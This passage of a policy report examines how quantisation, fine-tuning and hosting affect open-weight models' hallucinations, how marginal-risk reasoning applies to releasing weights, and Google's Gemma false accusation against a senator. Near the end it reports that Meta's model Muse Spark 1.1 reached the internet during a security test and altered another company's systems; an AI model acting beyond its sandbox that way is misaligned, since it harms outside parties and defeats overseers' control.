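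Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, measured how compression affected answers to 9,696 factual questions, such as who runs a given company. They tested several compression methods at each number of bits, and the table gives the range of results.

| Model | Original accuracy | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.3% | 63.0–63.2% | 60.1–60.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.1% | 73.0–73.1% | 25.2%, 70.3% and 70.6% |
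| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 77.0% | 71.4–72.2% |

The paper's list of models gives one version of Llama as 4-bit, but its results label the same version as 8-bit. The table counts it as 4-bit, as in the list.

The result of 25.2% came from a GPTQ version of Qwen 2.5 14B. It could still usually name a country's language (92%, down from 96%), but its accuracy on company chief executives fell from 58% to 2%. A few easy questions would not have revealed the problem. Qwen published this version itself, so the cause could be a fault in the developer's file or in how the researchers ran it. Wang and colleagues conclude that quantisation does not seriously damage factual recall, which fits most of their results but not this one.

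Longer answers show a similar pattern. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found that the factual accuracy of generated biographies was almost unchanged at 8 bits but fell at 4 bits. At 4 bits, models also got worse at finding information in long documents, which matters for a coding assistant that reads a large project.

Average accuracy can hide many changes to individual answers. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 8 or 9 billion weights on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. After mild compression, including 4-bit quantisation, 22% to 35% of previously correct answers became wrong. The models lost a larger share of their correct answers about well-known subjects than about obscure ones.

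A compressed model may still know some of the answers it gets wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording questions, without any compression, changed whether a model was right on up to 23% of them in some tests. Some models probably know an answer only well enough to give it some of the time, and compression, like rewording, may affect whether they do. The programmer still gets a different answer from the one the developer's tests would predict.

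Compression might also affect how often a model abstains, or declines to answer, but none of these studies counted abstentions before and after compression. The closest evidence is about confidence, which is based on the probability a model assigns to its own answer. In the PopQA tests, models' typical confidence in answers that became wrong after mild or moderate compression was still about 0.4 to 0.6. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence predicts when a model will abstain. A compressed model may therefore state many of its new errors as fact instead of abstaining.

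### What quantisation does to general benchmarks

Scores on general benchmarks also fall only a little at 4 bits but severely below that. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Bits per weight | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63.4% | 56.8% |
| 4 | 61.4% | 51.3% |
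| 3 | 49.1% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 1.0% |

Each MMLU question has four options, so the 2-bit model did no better than guessing. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found almost no loss at 4 bits in models that reason at length before answering, but at 3 bits one of them lost over 7% on a coding benchmark.

The compression method also matters. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), GPTQ did less damage than the other methods tested, while simple rounding to 4 bits hurt Qwen3-32B badly. But GPTQ also produced the version of Qwen 2.5 14B that failed so badly on facts. Customers can't predict the loss if a host tells them only that a model is "4-bit" or "GPTQ".

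A company that cares about facts when choosing a compressed model should check how many of the original model's right answers the compressed version still gets right, even if a two-point drop on MMLU seems negligible.

### How fine-tuning changes hallucination

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less reliable about facts it already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. Stopping the training early avoided much of this decline in accuracy.

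A company might run into this problem if it trains a coding assistant on the function names in its private library. It could avoid the problem by putting the library's manual in the prompt, but the model would then have to keep to the manual.

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its output on others. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the examples, their test could already detect a change in these continuations more than half the time. The test measured only whether the text was different, so the facts may have been just as accurate. But someone who tests a fine-tuned model only on coding would not know whether its accuracy on other subjects had changed.

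Fine-tuning can reduce hallucination if it rewards abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention earns r. A model that is right with probability p expects to earn p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 by answering, so answering pays only if

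p > (1 + r) / 2

When the reward for abstaining, r, is 0, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. When r is 0.4, it should answer if it is more than 70% likely to be right. If r is too high, the model learns to decline questions it could have answered. The study found that moderate rewards for abstention considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Other training against hallucination can reduce performance more. After Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned one model to stop inventing packages, it solved half as many coding problems.

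Rewarding a model for abstaining works less well when the model is confidently wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that some errors are common human misconceptions the model has picked up, rather than random guesses. The reward won't prevent these errors unless the model's confidence also becomes more accurate.

### Frozen versions and changing services

A company that has downloaded a model can run the same version months later to check whether it repeats an error, such as referring to a function that doesn't exist. The company can also test a replacement before switching.

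Closed services can change while customers are using them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its code answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. A person could ignore those marks, but a program that ran the answers directly would have failed. This evidence is old, and many developers of closed models now offer dated versions that should change less. Customers still can't keep a version after the developer retires it.

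An open model accessed through an API can change in the same way, as DeepSeek's may have done during Churilov's study. Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, chose four open models because their weights would stay fixed, then used them through APIs. Together AI ran one at 8-bit precision, and an 8-bit version of another answered a few of the questions. Requests for a third used the name "mistral-large-latest", which can point to a different model after an update. Anyone repeating the study would need to know which model versions it used and at what precision, not just the models' names.

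The surrounding software also affects a model's answers, so keeping the weights is not enough either. A copy of K2-0905 made before Moonshot corrected its chat template will keep the fault until someone updates the file. A frozen model also lacks later improvements and information about new library releases, so a company has to decide when an update is worth retesting everything.

### Finding the source of an error

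Suppose a coding assistant uses a fine-tuned open model hosted by a separate company, and it recommends a package that doesn't exist. Investigators can learn little about who caused the error from one wrong answer, because models choose tokens partly at random and small changes in wording can alter the result. They need to measure how often the error happens in each version of the model.

They could write 100 variations of the original request and send them to three versions: the base model at its published precision with the developer's recommended settings, the fine-tune in the same set-up, and the fine-tune as the host runs it. The table shows three possible results.

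| Base model | Fine-tune | Fine-tune at the host | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 errors | 30 errors | 30 errors | Developer |
| 3 errors | 30 errors | 30 errors | Fine-tuner |
| 3 errors | 3 errors | 30 errors | Host |

In the last case, the fine-tune would have made about 3 of the 30 errors anyway, so the host's changes probably caused about 90% of them. If the host had only doubled the error rate, from 3% to 6%, there would be about a 50% chance that any particular error would have happened anyway. It would also take roughly 750 requests to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

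Errors that appear when the published weights run under the recommended settings probably come from the developer, as do faults in any template or compressed version it publishes. Errors that appear only after fine-tuning probably come from the fine-tuner. Errors that appear only when a host runs the model probably come from the host's compression, sampling settings, context limit or software. If none of these versions repeats the error when tested alone, investigators should look at what the integrator added, such as an instruction to always give an answer.

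Some errors have more than one source. The vLLM failure occurred only because Moonshot's template hid a setting and vLLM ignored hidden settings. The tests can also show that a host's version differs without showing why. The method in *Ventor-QTest*, for example, cannot distinguish compression from a different model or a software fault, so investigators would need the host's records.

These tests depend on information that someone saved when the error happened:

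- the full text sent to the model, including the integrator's instructions and any documents, and the full output
- the exact versions of the base model, fine-tune and chat template
- the host, the date, the numerical precision and the compression method
- the sampling settings, the context limit and the version of the software that ran the model

The integrator usually has the text and the sampling settings, but the host may be the only one who knows the precision and software version. A host that runs several set-ups at once would also need to record which one handled each request.

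EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* helps if the error involves tool calls. It lets anyone send Moonshot's test requests to a provider hosting Kimi K2 and compare the results with those from the official API. An integrator could run the test before choosing a host and every month afterward, to have a record of how the host performed before any error.

Outsiders can test both Cursor's Composer 2 and its base model, Kimi K2.5. But only Cursor can provide the fine-tuned weights needed to test Composer 2 outside its usual hosting, so without Cursor's help, outsiders can't tell whether a new error came from the fine-tuning or the hosting. If a product's base model is closed, they can't run the base model independently either. They can compare the service's current answers with ones they saved earlier, or ask the developer to repeat the test.

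## Does lower reliability justify withholding a model's weights?

Lower reliability alone seldom justifies withholding a model's weights. If the developer keeps the weights but sells access to the model, its customers face the same errors. If it doesn't offer the model at all, some people will use a more reliable closed model, but others will stay with an older open model that makes more mistakes. Withholding reduces harm mainly when most of the likely users would otherwise have a more reliable model and would miss many of the new model's errors when checking its output.

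### The marginal-risk framework

Most arguments about releasing weights now turn on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a way to assess it for deliberate misuse. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
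2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For example, an open model that can describe a dangerous virus adds little at step 4 if the same information is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

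They also analyzed two cases themselves. They found that open models added little to the risk from programs that search software for weaknesses, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use them too. Open models did add considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people, since anyone could fine-tune an image model on a particular person and run it on a laptop. The finding on software weaknesses is now out of date, because by October 2026 Epoch AI's researchers had used an open model to produce working attacks on Firefox.

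The US government took a similar approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote under an executive order from President Biden. The report concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and it advised the government to collect evidence and be ready to act. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so the report no longer represents current policy, but its definition of marginal risk is still useful.

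According to NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, a chapter of that report, a risk is marginal only if it is greater when the weights are public than when they are private, greater than the risk from other technologies (including smaller models), and greater than the risk from weights that are already public.

### From misuse to error

The six steps also work for errors. The table applies them to a coding assistant that invents software packages.

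| Step | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Threat | How a programmer might install a package that the model invented and an attacker then registered |
| Existing risk | How often programmers already install harmful packages, with or without a model's advice |
| Existing defences | How many of these packages registry lookups and malware scans stop |
| Added risk | How many more harmful packages programmers would install after the release |
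| New defences | Whether integrators could add checks, or fine-tuners could retrain the model |
| Uncertainty | What the programmers would otherwise use, and how carefully they check |

Unlike an attacker, a programmer wants to avoid damage and will probably abandon a model that keeps making noticeable mistakes. Such mistakes therefore tend to reduce the number of people who use the model, which helps to limit the harm.

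NTIA's first condition rules out most errors, because publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model less accurate. Only errors that result from publication count, such as those that a host or fine-tuner introduces, or those that last longer because the developer can't correct every copy. A developer that thinks its model is too inaccurate to publish should therefore also hesitate to sell access to it.

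NTIA's other conditions fit errors less well. Its report covered models with at least tens of billions of weights and treated models below 10 billion as part of the background. That makes sense for weapons, but small models invent packages most often. NTIA also recommended audits of leading closed models, because what they can do is a good indicator of what open models will do later. Closed models' errors may be a weaker indicator of open models' errors, since how often a model guesses depends heavily on what its developer rewarded in training.

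### A worked example

Sometimes the choice is between publishing the weights and not offering the model at all, and then the comparison has to be with other models. For any group of users, the harm that a release adds is

added harm = N × (r − b) × h

where N is the number of tasks the group does with the new model, r is the new model's rate of uncaught errors per task, b is the rate for whatever the group would otherwise use, and h is the average harm per uncaught error. An uncaught error is one that gets past the programmer, the tests and any automatic checks. If a model makes 50 errors per 1,000 tasks and checks catch 80% of them, r is 10 per 1,000.

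Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish that model. The table divides a month of coding tasks by what the programmers would do without the model. All the numbers are invented, including the $200 of harm per uncaught error.

| Without the new model, programmers would use | Tasks | Uncaught errors per 1,000 tasks without it | With it | Added uncaught errors | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
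| A closed model | 300,000 | 6 | 10 | +1,200 | +$240,000 |
| An older open model | 200,000 | 20 | 10 | −2,000 | −$400,000 |
| No model, and write the code by hand | 50,000 | 12 | 10 | −100 | −$20,000 |
| No model, and leave the code unwritten | 50,000 | 0 | 10 | +500 | +$100,000 |
| Total | 600,000 | | | −400 | −$80,000 |

The release prevents 400 uncaught errors a month overall, even though the new model is less reliable than the closed one. But if 450,000 of the tasks would otherwise go to the closed model and only 50,000 to the older open one, the release would add 1,700 errors and $340,000 of harm. At these error rates, the release raises total harm if the closed model would otherwise handle more than about two thirds of the 500,000 tasks in the first two rows.

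Without the release, nobody would write the programs in the fourth row, so every error in them counts as added harm. But the value of those programs is also added. The expected harm is $2 per task (10 errors per 1,000 tasks at $200 each), so the release is still worthwhile for this group if the average program is worth more than $2.

Programmers who switch from the closed model accept 4 more uncaught errors per 1,000 tasks, or $0.80 of extra harm per task. That could be sensible if the new model is cheaper. On Artificial Analysis' coding tests, for example, Composer 2.5 cost $3.70 less per task than Claude Opus 4.7. But if the code runs a bank's payment system, the programmer's employer saves the money while the bank's customers may bear the harm.

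The token counts that routers publish don't show how many people would fall into each row, because they don't include which model each customer used before. A router could estimate these numbers by comparing each customer's choices in the weeks before and after a major open release.

If a developer withheld a model's weights, some customers would move to another new open model. Of the three strongest new open models in April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored highest on AA-Omniscience and DeepSeek V4 Pro lowest. Users might therefore have moved to a slightly less reliable model if Moonshot had withheld Kimi K2.6, but to a more reliable one if DeepSeek had withheld V4 Pro.

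### Why a benchmark gap doesn't settle the question

Benchmarks usually compare a new open model with the best closed one, which many of the open model's users would not have chosen. They also count all errors, but the harm comes from the uncaught ones. In the example, the open model makes 50 errors per 1,000 tasks and the closed one makes 30. Checks that catch 80% of errors leave 10 from the open model and 6 from the closed one. If an integrator adds checks that catch 90% of the open model's errors, 5 remain.

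A model that makes many obvious mistakes could do less harm than one that makes a few subtle ones. Looking up a package in the registry catches most invented names, and an invented function usually stops the program and takes a few minutes to fix. There is no equally simple check for a wrong encryption setting, which can expose customers' data for years.

AA-Omniscience leaves out easy questions and doesn't let models search, so a gap between two models' scores probably overstates how much their reliability differs in everyday use. Other gaps may understate the difference in harm, because a programmer who rarely sees a model make a mistake may stop checking its output and so miss more of the remaining errors.

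### What people gain from a release

Kapoor and colleagues don't weigh the benefits of releasing a model's weights, or the downsides of withholding them, in their framework. They list the benefits separately, and several of those benefits affect errors.

Privacy can limit which models a user can choose. People who run a model on their own machines don't have to share data with its developer, which Kapoor and colleagues consider especially important in healthcare and finance. If a hospital's rules forbid sending patient records to outside companies, withholding a new model's weights would leave it with an older open model or none. The new model could reduce the hospital's errors even if it is less accurate than the best closed one.

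Lower cost is a central argument in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and many other companies signed. The signatories want organisations to use cheap, specialised models for everyday work and keep the most expensive models for hard problems. An integrator that saves $3.70 per task could also spend some of that money on running more tests or having a second model review the code.

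Outside researchers can inspect an open model and look for errors that its developer missed. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that releasing the weights does not guarantee that anyone will do this research, and that some of it also requires the training data.

Other people can repair the faults they find in an open model, as Spracklen and colleagues did when they retrained open models to recommend fewer software packages that don't exist. A repair helps only the people who use the new version, and the original developer may be slow to learn about other faults. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of open models usually don't receive the user feedback and logs that developers of closed models use to improve them.

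Open models may also reduce the risk that many products fail in the same way at once. Kapoor and colleagues expect customised open models to vary more in their behaviour than products that all use the same closed model. The effect may be small for some errors, since the open and closed models in Churilov's study invented some of the same package names. Products based on the same open model could also share its mistakes.

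### Growth in total risk

Comparing each release with what already exists can let total risk grow gradually. Published weights stay in circulation, so each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each new open model adds 3% to the total harm from coding errors, and each developer calls that negligible. After ten releases, total harm is 34% higher. Two developers with equally poor models could also each cite the other's model to justify releasing their own.

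NTIA saw this problem and warned that assessing marginal risk doesn't make it wise to release an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist. A regulator could address it by also comparing total harm with a fixed baseline, such as its 2026 level, and acting if harm rises above a set limit. This would require measuring total harm, which is much harder than testing a model.

However, a rise in total harm isn't always a reason to withhold weights. If the rate of uncaught errors falls by 10% while use doubles, the number of uncaught errors rises by 80%, but each task is safer and people complete twice as many. Withholding the eleventh model also doesn't reduce the harm from the first ten, whereas better checks in coding tools would reduce errors from all of them, including the closed models. The objection shows that marginal risk shouldn't be the only test, but not that withholding weights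 is the right remedy.

### No way to recall the weights

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take the copies back. Microsoft concedes this in its letter, and NTIA notes that the French developer Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. When Google withdrew its open model Gemma from one of its services in 2025, copies people had already downloaded kept working.

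The same fault can do more harm in an open model because the developer cannot recall the weights after release. Suppose a faulty model causes 1,000 uncaught errors a month, and its developer corrects the fault after one month. If the model is closed, the developer can replace it for everyone, so the total is 1,000 errors. With an open model, the developer can only publish a corrected version. If 20% of the remaining users switch to it each month, the total is 1,000 + 800 + 640 and so on, which adds up to 5,000.

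This is less serious for errors than for misuse, because programmers want the corrected version, while attackers may prefer the old one. Updates to the largest models can also spread quickly, since most people use them through a limited number of hosts. NTIA makes a similar point about takedown requests, which work better for large or heavily used models because they are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Updates are slower to reach small models on people's own computers, and may never reach a fine-tune whose users don't know its base model.

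A developer's power to withdraw a model can also harm the model's users. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts one such withdrawal. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. A company that had tested its product with one of them would have had to switch immediately to another model with different errors.

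The fact that published weights can't be recalled is a better argument for delaying their release than for withholding them permanently. A developer can sell access through an API first, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3, and correct the faults that customers find before it publishes the weights. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault that would cause $5 million of harm after release, and a month of API use would reveal half of such faults. The delay would prevent $250,000 of harm on average (0.1 × 0.5 × $5 million), so it is worthwhile if a month without the weights costs people less than that.

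### Small harms across many users

Many errors are too small for anyone to report, but they add up. If each month a million programmers each lose ten minutes to mistakes that a better model would have avoided, together they lose about 167,000 hours a month, roughly the working time of 1,000 people. A developer that looks only for serious incidents would miss this loss.

The formula includes these losses because it multiplies by the number of tasks, but small benefits add up in the same way. If the model also saves each programmer an hour a month, the total saving is a million hours, six times the loss.

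This reply is weaker when the benefits and the harm go to different people, or when the errors are connected. If a popular model recommends the same insecure setting in 10,000 programs, an attacker who discovers the weakness in one can attack the rest. An estimate based on an average harm of $200 per error could be far too low. Kapoor and colleagues compare this kind of shared weakness to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that affected a large share of the world's computers because so many used the same types of processor. Popular closed models carry this risk too. The developer of a closed model can stop it from recommending the setting in new code, but can't recall the programs that already contain it.

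### Proposals for releasing or restricting weights

By 2026, few prominent proposals called for banning open weights altogether. The proposals differed mainly in what they would require developers to do before a release.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, favours release in tiers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers open a model only as far as they have shown that it is safe. Most models would stay open. Those that exceeded a safety threshold would go only to approved researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data, or into sandboxes, where people could use the model without access to its weights. Some models might never become open.

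Özcan and colleagues base their argument mostly on misuse, but they also warn that well-meaning people can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that standard tests often miss this. This risk is a good reason to test fine-tuned models.

Release tiers based on misuse risk could increase errors because they would withhold the most capable open models, which are often the most accurate. Small models that generate many nonexistent package names would remain freely available. In the worked example, the tiers would keep people on the older open model, with twice as many uncaught errors. Preventing attacks might still justify the tiers, but a regulator should account for the additional errors.

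In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends). Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and agrees with Microsoft's letter that they widen access and give customers more control. He disagrees that wider access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wants testing to settle the question.

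In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, by Gupta, Fuller and Speer, proposed a way to make American releases of open models more frequent. AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return for it, they would release capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Companies that build on open models could then plan around the next release. If the new models were more reliable than the open ones people already use, the schedule would also reduce errors.

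Industry asks for the broadest protection for open release. Microsoft and the other signatories ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions", and BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) recommends that lawmakers "tie responsibility to conduct, not release". BSA also wants official guidance on how to check where an open model came from and whether anyone has altered it. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported in December that BSA was still pressing lawmakers on this.

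These positions often match commercial interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to closed models, while Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models. Hosts such as Fireworks AI and Together AI, whose business depends on open models, also signed the letter. But OpenAI and Google signed too, so revenue doesn't fully predict a company's position.

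The US government's position was still unclear in the autumn. In early August, the White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release covered only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that officials were preparing to include powerful open models. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the unknowns.

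### Errors, cyberattacks and competition with China

A policy can make sense for security and do little about errors, or the reverse. Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop cyberattacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But legitimate businesses do suffer from coding assistants' mistakes, so a ban would change how many they face. The number would fall if they switched to better closed models and rise if they switched to weaker American open ones.

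Gupta, Fuller and Speer want American open models to replace Chinese ones, partly because Chinese developers are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules. That reason has little to do with how often a model is wrong. They also cite tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. Insecure code is an error for the programmer who receives it, but testing each model's code is a better guide to this problem than the developer's nationality. In Naser's study, the Chinese models invented a slightly smaller share of their citations than the American ones.

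According to an article in Tech Policy Press, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because the testing company made a mistake, and the model altered another company's systems. This incident was neither misuse nor factual error. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and the article argues that this version needs equally rigorous testing. The same reasoning applies to factual reliability, since a model's errors matter whether or not its weights are public.

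A minimum standard of factual reliability would be hard to set, however. A model that invents 5% of the packages it names may be good enough for a student's game but unacceptable for a bank's payment system that installs packages automatically. A single limit on release would be too strict for the student or too lenient for the bank. BSA's principle suits errors better than a single limit does, because the bank can choose another model or add checks. But publishing weights is also conduct, and a developer that knows its model often invents packages can warn the bank before the bank chooses a model.

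## What should a developer disclose when it releases weights, and can it withdraw them?

A developer that publishes weights should disclose how often the model answers factual questions correctly, wrongly or not at all, with and without search, and the test settings. It should also give people a way to report errors and state how long it will keep correcting them. It can later withdraw the model from its own services, but it can't remove copies from other people's machines. Google faced both issues in autumn 2025, when one of its open models invented an accusation against a US senator.

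### The false accusation against Senator Blackburn

Gemma is Google's family of open models, most of them small enough to run on a good laptop. At a Senate hearing in late October 2025, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn asked Google vice president Markham Erickson about false claims that Google's models, including Gemma, had allegedly made about Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who was suing the company. Erickson replied that hallucinations were a known issue and that Google was "working hard to mitigate them", according to a TechCrunch article that Blackburn's office republished in *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025).

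Blackburn then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about an answer Gemma had given about her. According to her letter, when a user asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma described an accusation by a state trooper during a 1987 campaign and supplied links to news articles. Blackburn wrote that there was never any such accusation or person, that the campaign took place in 1998, and that the links led to error pages and unrelated stories. She called the answer defamation and part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Two examples involving conservatives can't establish a political bias, though, without asking Gemma the same question about many politicians of both parties.

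On 31 October, Google announced on X that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where programmers try out its models. It had seen reports of "non-developers" asking Gemma factual questions there, and said it had "never intended this to be a consumer tool or model". Programmers could still use Gemma through Google's API or download the weights.

Google also replied to Blackburn, who rejected the reply on 21 November in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). By her account, Google called hallucinations unavoidable in language models, considered it enough to have removed the model from AI Studio, and distinguished "consumer products" from "developer models". Blackburn answered that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them.

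Blackburn also reported that Gemini, Google's main closed model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google could have prevented the error. One question is weak evidence about Gemini's reliability. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Starbuck alleges that Bard, an earlier closed Google service, made false statements about him in 2023. Adams (2026) allowed the suit to proceed without deciding whether Google was liable.

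Still, Google's reported claim that such answers are unavoidable is too strong. A small model can't know much about every politician, but the tiny MiniCPM5-1B's very low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that its developer can train it to abstain.

### Were factual questions foreseeable?

VentureBeat quoted Google's defence that Gemma models were "not meant for factual assistance or for consumers to use". People had to attest that they were developers to use AI Studio, which gives the defence some support. But VentureBeat pointed out that non-developers could still get in, and that AI Studio was easier for beginners than Vertex AI, Google's other platform.

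Restricting the model to developers also doesn't keep its answers from consumers, because developers build products for them. The model card for the Gemma 3 family, published with Google's *gemma 3 270m*, lists customer-service chatbots among the intended uses. It describes the models as well suited to "question answering" and suggests they could help researchers by answering questions about specific topics. NVIDIA, which hosted Gemma 3, described the model as "ready for commercial use" in its own *Gemma 3 model* card.

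The product page, Google's *Gemma 3*, advertised the models' scores on SimpleQA, which it described as a test of "simple, factual questions". Google had measured how well Gemma answered such questions, so it had good reason to expect people to ask them.

In Google's favour, it warned in the model card that the models "are not knowledge bases" and might state incorrect or outdated facts. Google also contends in Starbuck's suit that an accuracy disclaimer applied to its AI tools. And "question answering" can mean finding an answer in a supplied document, which the larger Gemma 3 models did fairly well. The table compares their scores on SimpleQA, where they answered from memory, and FACTS Grounding, where they had documents.

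| Gemma 3 model | SimpleQA, from memory | FACTS Grounding, with documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.2 | 36.4 |
| 4B | 4.0 | 70.1 |
| 12B | 6.3 | 75.8 |
| 27B | 10.0 | 74.9 |

Google could have used these results to write a much more useful warning that users should give the model a document and not rely on its memory for obscure facts. Instead, readers had to work this out from two rows in a long list of benchmarks. In the same list, the 27B model scored 85.5 on TriviaQA, another test of factual knowledge, before its final training to follow instructions. Readers who don't know how much harder SimpleQA is can't tell which score applies to a question about a senator's past campaigns.

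The defence is even less convincing for programming. A coding assistant often has to recall facts from training, such as the name of a package, the arguments of a function or the type of error that JavaScript raises. Yet *Gemma 4*, Google's launch post of April 2026, promotes the next generation of Gemma as a way to run a code assistant on one's own computer. If Gemma were unsuitable for factual questions, programmers would need to know which parts of their work they shouldn't use it for.

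### What the removal could prevent

Removing Gemma from AI Studio stopped people from using the model on that website. It did not affect the API, downloaded copies, other hosts or products built on the model, so Blackburn was right that Google had not contained it. Her figure of 200 million people who had downloaded Gemma is doubtful, because Google counts downloads rather than people. It had counted more than 400 million downloads by April 2026.

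The removal did affect some of the people most likely to believe a false answer. Visitors to AI Studio saw the model's output without the search tools and checks that an integrator might add. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* reports that visitors could also change the model's settings in ways that might make falsehoods more likely, and that the question about Blackburn was leading.

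But programmers lost an easy way to try Gemma before building on it, and Google did not tell VentureBeat whether it had saved their existing projects. A warning beside the text box, or a version with search switched on, might have prevented many of the same errors with less disruption for programmers. The removal was also temporary for the Gemma family as a whole, as Google put two Gemma 4 models on AI Studio five months later, on 2 April 2026.

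### What developers report about open and closed models

Google's release documents for Gemma 4 give less information about factual reliability than the Gemma 3 model card did. The table compares the Gemma 3 card with Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* card and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

| Information | Gemma 3 card | Gemma 4 card and report |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on short factual questions | SimpleQA, TriviaQA and others | No figures |
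| Keeping to supplied documents | FACTS Grounding | No figures |
| The same test with and without search | No figures | One exam, two models |
| Abstention or hallucination rate | No figures | No figures |
| Recommended sampling settings | None | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 |
| Weak domains | General warnings | General warnings |
| Accuracy after quantisation | No figures | No figures |

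The missing abstention rate makes even the published accuracy scores hard to use. Two models can have the same accuracy but state falsehoods at very different rates, as a Llama model and an older Gemma model did in *KGHaluBench*.

Google evidently has some of this information. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says that training on examples that hedge, refuse or attribute answers to the supplied text improved "factuality metrics" without harming other results. It doesn't name the metrics or give the scores.

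The results with and without search come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Search raised the 31B model's score from 19.5% to 26.5% and the 26B model's from 8.7% to 17.2%. An integrator can conclude that search helps, but can't reliably estimate from such a difficult exam how often either model would get a library's function names wrong.

Google also offers compressed versions of Gemma 4, whose weights are rounded to save memory. It trained the models to lose less accuracy from this rounding and reports a "minimal impact on quality". But it gives only memory sizes for the compressed models, such as 19.2 gigabytes instead of 64 for the 31B model, and no accuracy figures. This omission matters most for the smallest models, whose compressed versions store some weights at 2 bits. A Llama model not trained this way did no better than guessing on MMLU at 2 bits. Google's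 training should reduce that loss, but users can't tell by how much.

Google publishes more about factual accuracy for its closed models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also reported that the error rate fell by 55% on questions with search and by 35% on questions without it. These scores don't show that Gemini's documents are better in every respect, and accuracy alone doesn't show how often Gemini guesses. But Google clearly knows how to test a model with and without search, and could do the same for Gemma.

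Moonshot helps hosts more than Google does by publishing tests of hosted copies of its models. Developers of closed models have less need to publish such tests because they run the models themselves. In July 2026, Google also began phasing out customers' control over temperature, top-p and top-k in the Gemini API.

### Release norms and what they would cost

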